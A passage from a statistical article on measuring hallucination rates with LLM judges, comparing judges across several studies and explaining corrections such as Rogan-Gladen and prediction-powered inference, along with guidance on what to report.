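| GPT-4o | 73.9 | +4.2 |
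| GPT-5 | 68.7 | +2.9 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.9 | +1.7 |
| Llama-4 (109B) | 72.3 | −0.7 |

On ShareGPT's captions, averaging the scores of two mid-range judges, GPT-5-mini and Llama-4, worked slightly better than using Gemini-3-Pro alone. Averaging gave worse results on Llama-4's own captions, where Llama-4 is a much weaker judge than GPT-5-mini. On Gemini-3-Pro's captions, the gain was small. Averaging can't reveal a subtle error that both judges miss.

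### Five judges on a dental coach

Text-only judges can differ just as widely. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) compared five judges on an AI coach that reads a clinical scenario and a dental hygiene student's response, then gives feedback. The researchers trained two small models as coaches, Qwen3-8B and Granite-4.1-8B, and had each answer the same 200 scenarios.

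For the hallucination check, the judges saw the scenario and the coach's answer but no reference answer. They flagged the whole answer if it presented something as fact that was invented or unsupported by the scenario, or if it added details about the patient that nobody had supplied.

| Judge | Qwen3-8B answers flagged | Granite-4.1-8B answers flagged | Gap in points (95% interval) | Flags no other judge raised | Flags another judge confirmed |
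|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 39.0% | 21.5% | 17.5 (9.0 to 26.5) | 39 | 68% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 20.0% | 17.0% | 3.0 (−4.5 to 10.5) | 15 | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 19.0% | 15.5% | 3.5 (−4.0 to 11.0) | 8 | 88% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | 14.0% | 11.5% | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 2 | 96% |
| Granite-4.2-30B | 4.5% | 3.5% | 1.0 (−3.0 to 5.0) | 3 | 81% |

The measured hallucination rate for Qwen3-8B is 4.5% with Granite-4.2-30B as the judge and 39% with GPT-6.1 Sol. A developer who used Granite might consider the coach nearly ready for students, while one who used GPT-6.1 Sol would probably train it further.

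All five judges flagged Qwen3-8B more often than Granite-4.1-8B, but the difference is clearly different from zero only for GPT-6.1 Sol. The judges' agreement is weaker evidence than five separate studies would be, because they all read the same 400 answers. If Qwen3-8B happened to write a few unusually bad answers, those would raise its flag rate under all five judges.

Much of that gap comes from flags that no other judge raised. Of GPT-6.1 Sol's 39 lone flags, 29 were on Qwen3-8B's answers and 10 on Granite-4.1-8B's. Without them, the two rates would be 24.5% and 16.5%, and the gap would shrink from 17.5 points to 8. Eleven of Qwen3-8B's answers ran on until they hit the length limit, often with repeated or made-up text. These broken answers aren't the main cause of GPT-6.1 Sol's gap, since leaving them out reduces it only to 16.1 points.

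The lone flags could be false alarms or errors that only GPT-6.1 Sol had enough knowledge to detect. DeShong and colleagues can't tell which, because no dental expert has graded the answers. They plan to include the lone flags in a later expert review.

The share of confirmed flags doesn't measure accuracy either. If a judge flags only obvious errors, other judges will usually agree with it, while a judge that knows more about dentistry will sometimes be right when no other judge agrees. Granite-4.2-30B had 81% of its flags confirmed, but it often passed answers that at least two other judges had flagged.

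Even the two commercial judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, agreed only moderately, giving the same verdict on 80.5% of the answers. Given how often each flagged an answer, they would agree about 63% of the time by chance, so their kappa is about 0.47. That is in the same range as human agreement in some of the harder annotation studies.

### When judges match people closely

Other papers report near-perfect agreement between their judges and people, such as GPT-4's 97% in HALP. Agreement in HALP was probably high mainly because the task was easy. Two thirds of the questions have a yes-or-no answer, and if the right answer is "yes" and the model answered "no", a judge doesn't need to see the image or know anything about the subject.

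People also found the task easy. The three experts who labeled the sample agreed closely, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two annotators) of 0.89. Mickus and colleagues' annotators, who had to look for unsupported claims in free answers about images, agreed far less. A judge's 97% on HALP's questions is therefore weak evidence of how well it would do on a 200-word description.

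Strong judges can get very different results on the same task. *Seeing Clearly without Training* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces RSHBench, a test with 371 questions about satellite and aerial images. The tested model explains its reasoning and then answers. Three judges see the image, question, reference answer and response, and decide whether anything in the response lacks support in the image. The researchers compared the judges' decisions with human labels on 100 responses.

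| Judge | Agreement with people | Kappa with people | Agreement with the judges' majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95% | 0.89 | 95% |
| Qwen3-max | 75% | 0.50 | 93% |
| Gemini-3-pro | 67% | 0.32 | 81% |

Gemini-3-pro comes last here but was the best judge in HalDec-Bench. The images here are very different from those in HalDec-Bench, and the judge has to assess a chain of reasoning instead of a single sentence. So a judge's record on ordinary photographs doesn't show that it can judge satellite images.

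The last column covers all the responses, not just the 100 with human labels. Qwen3-max matched the majority vote on 93% of the responses but matched the human labels on only 75% of the sample. The majority vote includes Qwen3-max's own vote, which inflates the 93%. Comparing the judges only with each other would have made Qwen3-max look nearly as good as GPT-5.2.

The human-labeled sample may also have been unusually hard. Based on how often each model agreed with people, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-max could have agreed with each other on at most 80 of the 100 responses, compared with about 88% of the full set. GPT-5.2's 95% agreement with people is impressive on such a sample, but it comes from a single set of 100 labels.

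Severity scores can also look close to human judgment. In *Target-Aware Curation of Hallucination Stress Tests for Large Language Models*, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a procedure that rewrites a prompt step by step until a chosen model hallucinates. LLaMA-8B, a small judge given the prompt and its source text, rates how badly each answer hallucinates on a scale from 0 to 100. An expert rescored 50 of the final answers, and 45 of the expert's scores were within 10 points of the judge's.

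However, most of the answers in the expert's sample had high scores, which makes agreement easier. Lee and colleagues separately used a language model to check 1,000 answers for individual claims that the source didn't support, and found at least one in 577 answers. LLaMA-8B had given 756 of the 1,000 answers a score of 80 or more, so at least 179 answers got a high score although the check found no unsupported claim in them. Some of these may contain faulty reasoning, which a search for unsupported claims can miss. Half of the prompts were designed to provoke such reasoning.

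### Running a judge again, or replacing it

A judge can also give different results on the same answers, as VeriScore did when Amatya and colleagues ran it twice. Saito and colleagues improved a judge by averaging its scores over several runs. They had Llama-4 (109B) explain its reasoning before scoring, and set a high temperature, which makes a model's word choices more random, so that the explanation and score could differ each time. On GPT-4o's captions, the AUROC was 71.1% with one run, 74.4% with the scores of five runs averaged, and 75.0% with ten.

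Averaging runs helps because each run contains some random error. If a study runs such a judge only once, that error stays in the labels, though much of it may cancel out in a rate based on thousands of sentences.

Setting the temperature to zero makes a judge more repeatable but not more accurate. DeShong and colleagues did this with their three local judges, but couldn't set the temperature for the two commercial judges, which they used through a chat interface. The local judges failed to return some scores, and failed in the same way when those cases were rerun. DeShong and colleagues also cite a study in which two small judges gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with human ratings.

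Lee and colleagues repeated their whole procedure three times on 200 test cases. The standard deviation of the average severity score was between 0.4 and 2.8 points out of 100. This variation comes from the rewritten prompts and the answers as well as the judge. The scores of individual answers may have varied much more than the average.

Replacing the judge with a newer version has a larger effect. In HalDec-Bench, the average AUROC rose from 65.9% with GPT-4o to 77.9% with GPT-5, and from 68.1% with Gemini-2.0-flash to 79.8% with Gemini-3-Pro. Under the same bell-curve assumption as before, with 10% of correct sentences wrongly flagged, GPT-4o would catch about 24% of the errors and GPT-5 about 42%. A benchmark that switched from GPT-4o to GPT-5 would therefore report more hallucinations in the same captions, and readers who compared the old and new figures might think the describing models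 had gotten worse.

Lee and colleagues' published results for three judges show how large such a shift can be. The table gives the average severity of the final answers to prompts meant to provoke unsupported additions. An attempt usually counts as a success if the rewriting moves the answer into a higher severity category.

| Judge | Average severity | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-8B | 82.2 | 71.4% |
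| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.3 | 46.0% |
| LLaMA-3B | 62.2 | 63.0% |

Severity is 20 points lower with LLaMA-3B as the judge than with LLaMA-8B. The gap reflects more than how strictly the judges score, because each judge's feedback also guides the rewriting, so the judges rated different answers. The ranking of the judges also depends on the measure. Qwen2.5-7B gave higher severity scores than LLaMA-3B but recorded fewer successes, partly because each judge has its own cutoffs between categories.

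### Level or order?

If every judge ranked models in the same order, developers could use any judge to pick the best model, even if the judges reported different hallucination rates. Some evidence points to such agreement. All five judges of the dental coach put Granite-4.1-8B ahead. In Valjakka and colleagues' study, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 reported very different rates but ranked the answering models in the same order. Lee and colleagues found that rewriting prompts increased hallucination under every judge they tried.

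RSHBench is a clear counterexample. The table shows the share of responses that each judge considered hallucinated.

| Model | GPT-5.2 as judge | Qwen3-max as judge | Gemini-3-pro as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 48.5% | 48.8% | 66.6% |
| GPT-4o | 50.7% | 49.3% | 45.6% |
| GeoZero | 52.6% | 47.4% | 64.2% |
| GLM-4.6v | 53.4% | 46.4% | 47.7% |
| LLaMA-3.2-90B | 54.5% | 53.9% | 52.3% |
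| Gemini-2.5-pro | 55.8% | 49.6% | 45.3% |
| Claude-3-7 | 62.3% | 51.8% | 56.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 64.2% | 58.0% | 56.9% |

GPT-5.2 ranks LLaVA-1.5-7B best of the eight models, while Gemini-3-pro ranks it worst. The rankings by GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-max are fairly similar, with a rank correlation of 0.71. Gemini-3-pro's ranking correlates at about −0.2 with GPT-5.2's and hardly at all with Qwen3-max's.

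Most of the disagreement comes from two models. Gemini-3-pro's rates are higher than GPT-5.2's by 12 points for GeoZero and 18 points for LLaVA-1.5-7B, but 2 to 11 points lower for the other six models. Without GeoZero and LLaVA-1.5-7B, the correlation between the two judges' rankings would be about 0.66. Gemini-3-pro's judgments matched people's least often, so its ranking is probably the least reliable of the three.

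The choice of judge can also decide whether a method appears to work. Liu, Zhang and colleagues developed RADAR, which makes a model zoom in on the relevant part of an image before it answers. With RADAR, GeoZero's hallucination rate fell by about 12 points when GPT-5.2 was the judge and 13 when Qwen3-max was, but it stayed at about 64% when Gemini-3-pro was. The paper's main result, a fall from 49.9% to 38.8%, uses the majority vote of the three judges.

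A statistically significant result can still be wrong if the judge is unreliable. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs*, had three small models judge the same answers to mental health questions. One task was to decide whether an answer advised the patient to seek medical care. According to the judge Olmo, answers gave this advice more often when the patient's question lacked detail, while the judge Qwen found that they gave it less often. Both differences were statistically significant.

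The three judges had an average kappa of only 0.118 on this and two similar labels. These labels concern medical advice, not hallucination, and the judges had only 7 to 13 billion parameters. Stronger judges might agree more, but the problem isn't limited to small models. A significance test accounts for chance variation between answers but not for a judge's consistent mistakes, and adding more answers only makes those mistakes look more certain.

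A judge can change the order of models when its mistakes depend on which model wrote the text, but not when it is stricter by the same amount for all of them. The difference in strictness between two judges can vary even within one study. DeShong and colleagues trained two models on three amounts of data each, which gave six versions of the coach. GPT-6.1 Sol flagged more answers than Claude Sonnet 5.5 for all six, but the difference ranged from 3.5 to 23.5 points, so subtracting a fixed amount from GPT-6.1 Sol's rates would not reproduce Claude Sonnet 5.5's.

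A judge's ranking of models is most reliable when their error rates are far apart. People found errors in 26.6% of ShareGPT's sentences and 6.5% of GPT-5's, so a judge would have to be very poor to reverse their order. GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro differ by only about one percentage point, and judges detect errors much better in GPT-5's captions, so a judge could easily rank Gemini-3-Pro ahead of GPT-5. For gaps this small, researchers need human labels for each model they compare, because a judge that is accurate on one model's text may not be as accurate on another's.

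## Correcting a measured share for the judge's errors

The sentences a judge flags are of two kinds: hallucinated sentences that it catches, and correct sentences that it flags by mistake. If t is the true hallucination rate, the judge will on average report

measured rate = sensitivity × t + (1 − specificity) × (1 − t)

Suppose a judge catches 80% of hallucinated sentences (sensitivity 0.80) and wrongly flags 5% of correct ones (specificity 0.95). The table shows this judge's results for three models.

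| True rate | Hallucinations caught | False alarms | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 24.0% | 3.5% | 27.5% |
| 20% | 16.0% | 4.0% | 20.0% |
| 6.5% | 5.2% | 4.7% | 9.9% |

The judge understates the worst model's share of hallucinated sentences because that model produces many hallucinations, some of which the judge misses. It overstates the best model's share because nearly all of that model's sentences are correct, and the judge wrongly flags 5% of them. The two kinds of mistake cancel when the true share is 20%.

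The worst and best models differ by 23.5 points, but the gap in the judge's measurements is 17.6. The judge's errors multiply every gap by the same factor, sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0.75 here. This factor, called Youden's index, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge whose flags are unrelated to the truth.

### Working back to the true rate

Solving the equation for t gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

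true rate = (measured rate − (1 − specificity)) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the best model, this gives (0.099 − 0.05) / 0.75, or 6.5%. In practice, researchers have to estimate the sensitivity and specificity from units that people have also labeled.

Ravikumar (2026), in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, tried the correction on models that recommend products, where a hallucination is a title that isn't in the catalog. A language model judged whether each title was in the catalog, and a person checked 201 of the titles. For toys, the four models' measured rates ran from 49.3% to 61.0%. The correction widened this range to 44.4%–65.4%, so the gap between the best and worst models grew from 12 points to 21.

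For films, the measured rates were only 0.6% to 2.7%, and the correction put three of the four below zero. Ravikumar attributes this to having just three labeled film titles from outside the catalog, but the paper's figures point instead to the estimate of the judge's false-alarm rate. They imply that the judge made one mistake on 43 film titles, rejecting one of the 40 that were in the catalog. That is a false-alarm rate of 2.5%, higher than three of the four measured rates. But one mistake in 40 is compatible with a false-alarm rate anywhere from almost 0% to about 13%, so this sample can't show how many of the flagged films were real. To measure a low hallucination rate, researchers need human labels for many correct units.

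### Accurate judges with biased totals

A judge's recall and precision are both calculated from the number of hallucinations it catches. Dividing recall by precision cancels that number and leaves flagged units over truly hallucinated units, so

measured rate / true rate = recall / precision

This makes it easy to check published judges for bias. Zhao and colleagues checked GPT-4's labels for the sentence-level hallucination ratio (SHR) with and without the facts they had added. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) compares GPT-5 mini with human labels on 1,853 answers to TruthfulQA questions. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tests a judge of hallucinated code on 138 responses.

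| Judge | Agreement with people | Recall | Precision | Measured / true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 for SHR, without added facts | 88.3% | 89.4% | 88.8% | 1.01 |
| GPT-4 for SHR, with added facts | 95.8% | 92.3% | 97.8% | 0.94 |
| GPT-5 mini, TruthfulQA | 95.3% | 99.5% | 91.3% | 1.09 |
| Judge of hallucinated code | 94% | 93% | 89% | 1.04 |

The added facts made GPT-4 more accurate on individual sentences but made its total count of hallucinations less accurate. Without them, its misses and false alarms nearly canceled out, but with them it counted about 6% too few hallucinations. GPT-5 mini agreed with people about as often but counted 9% too many, because it missed only 4 wrong answers and rejected 83 right ones.

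Zhao and colleagues' figures are slightly inconsistent. The precision and recall with the added facts imply that 50% to 54% of the checked sentences were hallucinated and that GPT-4 judged just under 95% of them correctly. An accuracy of 95.84% would require only about a third of the sentences to be hallucinated. The difference is too small to change the direction of the bias.

The ratio applies only to the text it was measured on, because precision depends on how common hallucinations are. If only 10% of a better model's sentences were hallucinated, GPT-4 with the added facts would measure 11.4%, which is too high instead of too low. GPT-5 mini would measure 13% for a model whose true rate is 5%.

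Ravikumar therefore chose between judges by net bias, which is false alarms minus misses, divided by the number of units. F1, the usual criterion, can be high for a useless judge. A rule that accepted every title as real had an F1 of 0.78 for recognizing titles in the catalog, higher than one of the actual title-matching rules, though it would give a hallucination rate of 0% for any model.

Raw judge scores can be unsafe for significance tests even when the judge agrees closely with people. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) found in simulations that tests on raw scores too often show differences that don't exist. For many measures of agreement on numeric scores, the risk of these false positives was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". One likely reason is that a consistent judge adds little noise, so even a small bias looks statistically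 significant. For yes-or-no labels and Cohen's kappa, high agreement didn't remove the risk entirely.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, doesn't need the judge's sensitivity or specificity. People label a random sample of the units, the judge labels those and many more, and the sample shows how far off the judge is on average:

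PPI estimate = judge's rate on the unlabeled units + (human rate − judge's rate on the labeled units)

Suppose the judge flags 9.9% of 1,000 unlabeled sentences. On another 200 sentences, people flag 7.0% and the judge flags 10.5%. The judge's rate is 3.5 points too high on those 200, so we subtract 3.5 points from 9.9% to get a corrected estimate of 6.4%.

A later version, PPI++, starts from the human rate and decides how much to trust the judge:

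PPI++ estimate = human rate + λ × (judge's rate on the unlabeled units − judge's rate on the labeled units)

With λ = 1 this is ordinary PPI, and with λ = 0 it uses only the human labels. The best λ in the example is about 0.43, which gives an estimate of 6.7%. If the judge is poor, the best λ falls toward zero and the estimate relies mostly on the human labels. Rogan and Gladen's formula lacks this safeguard, because a poor judge makes its denominator small, which magnifies any error in the numerator.

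*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives the variance of each method. The table shows the standard error, in percentage points, that the paper's formulas give for the judge with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity, using 1,000 unlabeled sentences and a random sample of 200 labeled ones. The calculation treats the sentences as independent.

| Method | True rate 6.5% | True rate 30% |
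|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| PPI | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| PPI++ | 1.4 | 2.3 |

At a true rate of 6.5%, both Rogan-Gladen and ordinary PPI give less precise estimates than using only the human labels for the 200 sentences. The judge's raw rate has a standard error of only 0.9 points, but it is 3.4 points too high, so its narrow confidence interval would usually miss the true rate.

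*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* calculates when Rogan-Gladen gives a better estimate than human labels alone, assuming unlimited text for the judge. If sensitivity and specificity are both 95%, the correction is better only when the true rate is between about 6% and 94%. If both are 90%, the range narrows to between 17% and 83%, and if both are below about 85%, the correction is never better. None of the seven judges the paper tested on chatbot comparisons was accurate enough. Researchers can make the corrected estimate more precise by choosing which sentences people label. For the model with a 6.5% rate, the paper's rule would split 200 labels into about 36 hallucinated and 164 correct sentences, which lowers the standard error to 2.5 points, compared with 3.0 for an even split.

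Chen and colleagues found larger differences when the judge was weak or labels were few. In simulations with a judge that was right 60% of the time, Rogan-Gladen's intervals were roughly ten times as wide as PPI++'s. They also had two models predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred, with human labels for a tenth of about 400 to 500 comparisons. The average 90% interval was 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 with Rogan-Gladen.

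As a rule of thumb, Arawjo suggests using a judge with PPI only if its squared correlation with human labels is at least 0.4, and considers a judge below 0.2 too poor to help. The judge in the table has a squared correlation of 0.59 when 30% of sentences are hallucinated but only 0.38 when 6.5% are. Arawjo's software does not report statistics with fewer than 15 human labels. At a rate of 6.5%, 15 labels would include about one hallucination, so the minimum should be much higher for accurate models.

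### Labels from a different set of texts

PPI's advantage depends on the labeled units being a random sample of the text under evaluation. Suppose researchers have labels only for an older set of sentences, of which 30% were hallucinated. The judge's rate was 2.5 points too low on that set, so PPI would add 2.5 points to the judge's 9.9% for the new set and give 12.4%, almost double the true 6.5%. Rogan-Gladen would still give 6.5%, because it requires only that the judge's sensitivity and specificity be the same on both sets.

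*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) compared Rogan-Gladen with its own method, which learns from the judge's numeric scores. When the labeled and test sets had different shares of correct answers, Rogan-Gladen's average bias was below 0.7 points, while the paper's method was off by up to 14 points. When the shares matched, the paper's method needed fewer labels than Rogan-Gladen.

Researchers often have people check mainly the doubtful units and must then reweight the results. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), experts looked for missed hallucinations among 300 claims. They checked all 11 claims that the judges disputed but only 89 of the other 289. The disputed claims were 11% of the checked claims but under 4% of all 300. Without reweighting, the estimated miss rate would have been about three times too high.

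A sample drawn by verdict, such as the audit of VeriScore by Amatya and colleagues, needs a different formula because it measures how often each verdict is wrong rather than the judge's sensitivity. Where the two researchers agreed, 65% of the claims VeriScore rejected and 3% of those it accepted were actually unsupported. VeriScore rejected about 65% of the untrained model's biography claims, so if the same shares hold there, the corrected rate is 0.65 × 65% + 0.03 × 35%, or about 43%. These shares depend on how common unsupported claims are, so they would be unreliable for a much better or worse model.

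All these corrections assume the human labels are correct. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that if people make mistakes, the judge's estimated sensitivity describes its agreement with those people. For example, if 10% of sentences are hallucinated, annotators who catch 90% of them and wrongly flag 2% of correct sentences will flag 10.8% of all sentences. Compared with these annotators, a perfect judge appears to miss 17% of hallucinations, and the correction changes its accurate 10% to 10.8%. The paper shows how to undo this if the annotators' error rates are known and their mistakes are unrelated to the judge's. The second condition is doubtful for subtle hallucinations, which people and models may both overlook.

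### One calibration for several models

HalDec-Bench found that judges catch fewer errors in stronger models' captions. A single estimate of the judge's sensitivity and specificity may therefore not suit every describing model, although labeling a sample for each one is expensive.

Suppose the judge's sensitivity is 80% on an old model's sentences but only 50% on a new model's, with a specificity of 95% on both. If the true hallucination rates are 30% for the old model and 20% for the new one, the judge would flag 27.5% and 14% of their sentences. Correcting both rates with the old model's sensitivity and specificity gives 30% and 12%. The true improvement is 10 points, but it appears as 13.5 points in the raw rates and 18 points in the corrected rates.

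Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, derives the size of this error. Written for hallucinations, it is

error = (change in sensitivity × t + change in false-alarm rate × (1 − t)) / old Youden's index

Here t is the new model's true rate, and the example gives −0.30 × 0.20 / 0.75, or −8 points. Because the formula divides by Youden's index, the error grows as the judge gets worse.

Li tested the problem on coding agents, where running a program's tests shows whether a fix works. Li compared 20 pairs of successive agent versions on 250 software issues, with three models as judges. Applying the old version's calibration to the new one raised the average error in the comparison from 3.8 points to 19.5. In a follow-up with eight versions of another agent, the judges accepted failed fixes more often when the agent was more capable. This pattern matches the HalDec-Bench result, although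 these are not hallucination rates.

Shared calibration can even reverse a comparison between models. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, judges assessed two models' reasoning on multiple-choice biology questions. Gemma 3's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5's. The judge Mistral Large had a Youden's index of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, which is hardly better than guessing.

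| Method | Gemma's estimated lead in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, Qwen's labels for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate labels for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels for each model | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Only PPI++ clearly puts the better model ahead, and even its interval misses the true lead. On math questions, the judge didn't perform clearly better on one model than on the other, and the models were practically tied, but shared calibration still gave Qwen a significant lead of 8.9 points.

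The safest approach is to label a sample of each model's current output. To compare two models, Li recommends labeling both models' answers to the same tasks. Adding the judge to such an audit may not save much work, though, since it narrowed Li's intervals by only 5% with 80 labeled tasks.

### Do SHR's improvements exceed the noise?

Even a perfect judge's rate would vary with the choice of images, and it varies more when errors cluster. With an average of s sentences per description and a correlation of ρ between sentences in the same description, the variance grows by a factor known as the design effect:

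design effect = 1 + (s − 1) × ρ

Zhao and colleagues' descriptions have about 4.2 sentences each, so an assumed correlation of 0.2 would multiply the variance by about 1.6. The increase can be larger when the groups are larger. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) applies the formula to a test with 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. With about 860 questions per subject, a correlation of only 0.001 would nearly double the variance.

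Researchers don't have to estimate the correlation if they use a cluster bootstrap. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) describes the method for several texts by the same person. For image descriptions, it works as follows:

1. Draw 200 images at random from the 200 in the test, allowing repeats.
2. Keep every sentence about each drawn image, from both models if the goal is to compare them.
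3. Draw the images with human labels in the same way, and recalculate the judge's sensitivity and specificity.
4. Calculate the corrected rates and their difference.
5. Repeat this thousands of times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Resampling related items together makes the intervals wider, but not always by much. In *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), which compares research ideas written by models, resampling whole groups of related comparisons made the intervals 11% to 27% wider and never changed the ranking. In *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), which studies medical hallucinations, resampling whole responses instead of sections moved the ends of the recall intervals by at most 3 points.

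Zhao and colleagues reported falls in SHR of 2.9, 2.1 and 2.7 points. Whether these falls exceed the noise depends on how similar each model's errors are before and after training. If both versions fail on the same images, much of the noise cancels in the difference. The paper doesn't report that similarity, so the table assumes correlations between the two versions' rates on an image. It also assumes 830 sentences per model, a rate of 47% and a correlation of 0.2 between sentences about the same image.

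| Correlation between the two versions | 95% margin of error for the fall |
|---|---|
| 0 | ±6.1 points |
| 0.5 | ±4.3 points |
| 0.8 | ±2.7 points |

For each model's fall to be statistically significant on its own, the correlation would have to be about 0.8 for MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA-1.5 and 0.9 for InstructBLIP. That seems high for models that wrote new descriptions after training, though the training only slightly changed the results of LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP on other tests.

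The three results together are stronger evidence than any one of them. The measured ratio fell by an average of 2.6 points, with a margin of error of about ±2.5 points if the correlation is 0.5 and the three models' changes are unrelated. So the training probably reduced the ratio a little, but 200 images are too few to say by how much for any particular model. With the same correlation, a test would need about 900 images for an 80% chance of detecting a fall of 2.9 points.

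Correcting for GPT-4's errors hardly changes this. With the sensitivity and specificity from the check with added facts, MiniGPT-4's ratio rises from 47.3% to about 50%, and the three falls become 3.2, 2.3 and 3.0 points, with margins of error that grow by the same factor. The correction assumes that GPT-4 judges the model equally well before and after training, which is questionable because the training rewarded descriptions that stick to the annotations. When half the sentences are correct, a 5-point drop in GPT-4's false-alarm rate would lower SHR by 2.5 points even if the model hallucinated just as much.

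### What to report with a hallucination percentage

Statistics of any kind are rare in this field. Arawjo cites a survey in which only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers reported any. Someone who wants to reproduce a hallucination percentage needs the following information:

- **The texts:** the describing model and its version, the prompts, the images or topics, the method for choosing words, the length limit, the average length of the outputs and the number of refusals.
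- **The unit:** sentences, claims, words or whole responses. For claims, this includes the model and prompt that split the text, and any rule for removing claims.
- **The calculation:** whether the rate pools all units or averages over texts, and how it treats empty answers and irrelevant content.
- **The reference and criterion:** what the judge checks against, whether true but unsupported statements count, and what weight uncertain, hedged and partly supported statements get.
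- **The judge:** its exact version, full prompt, temperature, number of runs and any cutoff score, and whether it sees the image.
- **The human labels:** how many there are, how the researchers chose the units, what instructions the annotators had and how far they agreed.
- **The judge's errors:** the numbers of caught hallucinations, misses, false alarms and correctly accepted units, separately for each describing model. Valjakka and colleagues report false alarms and misses alongside kappa, which doesn't show the direction of the errors.
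- **The correction:** the raw rate, the corrected rate, the method, and whether several models share one calibration.
- **The interval:** which units the researchers resampled, and whether the interval covers the choice of texts, the human labels and repeated runs of the judge.
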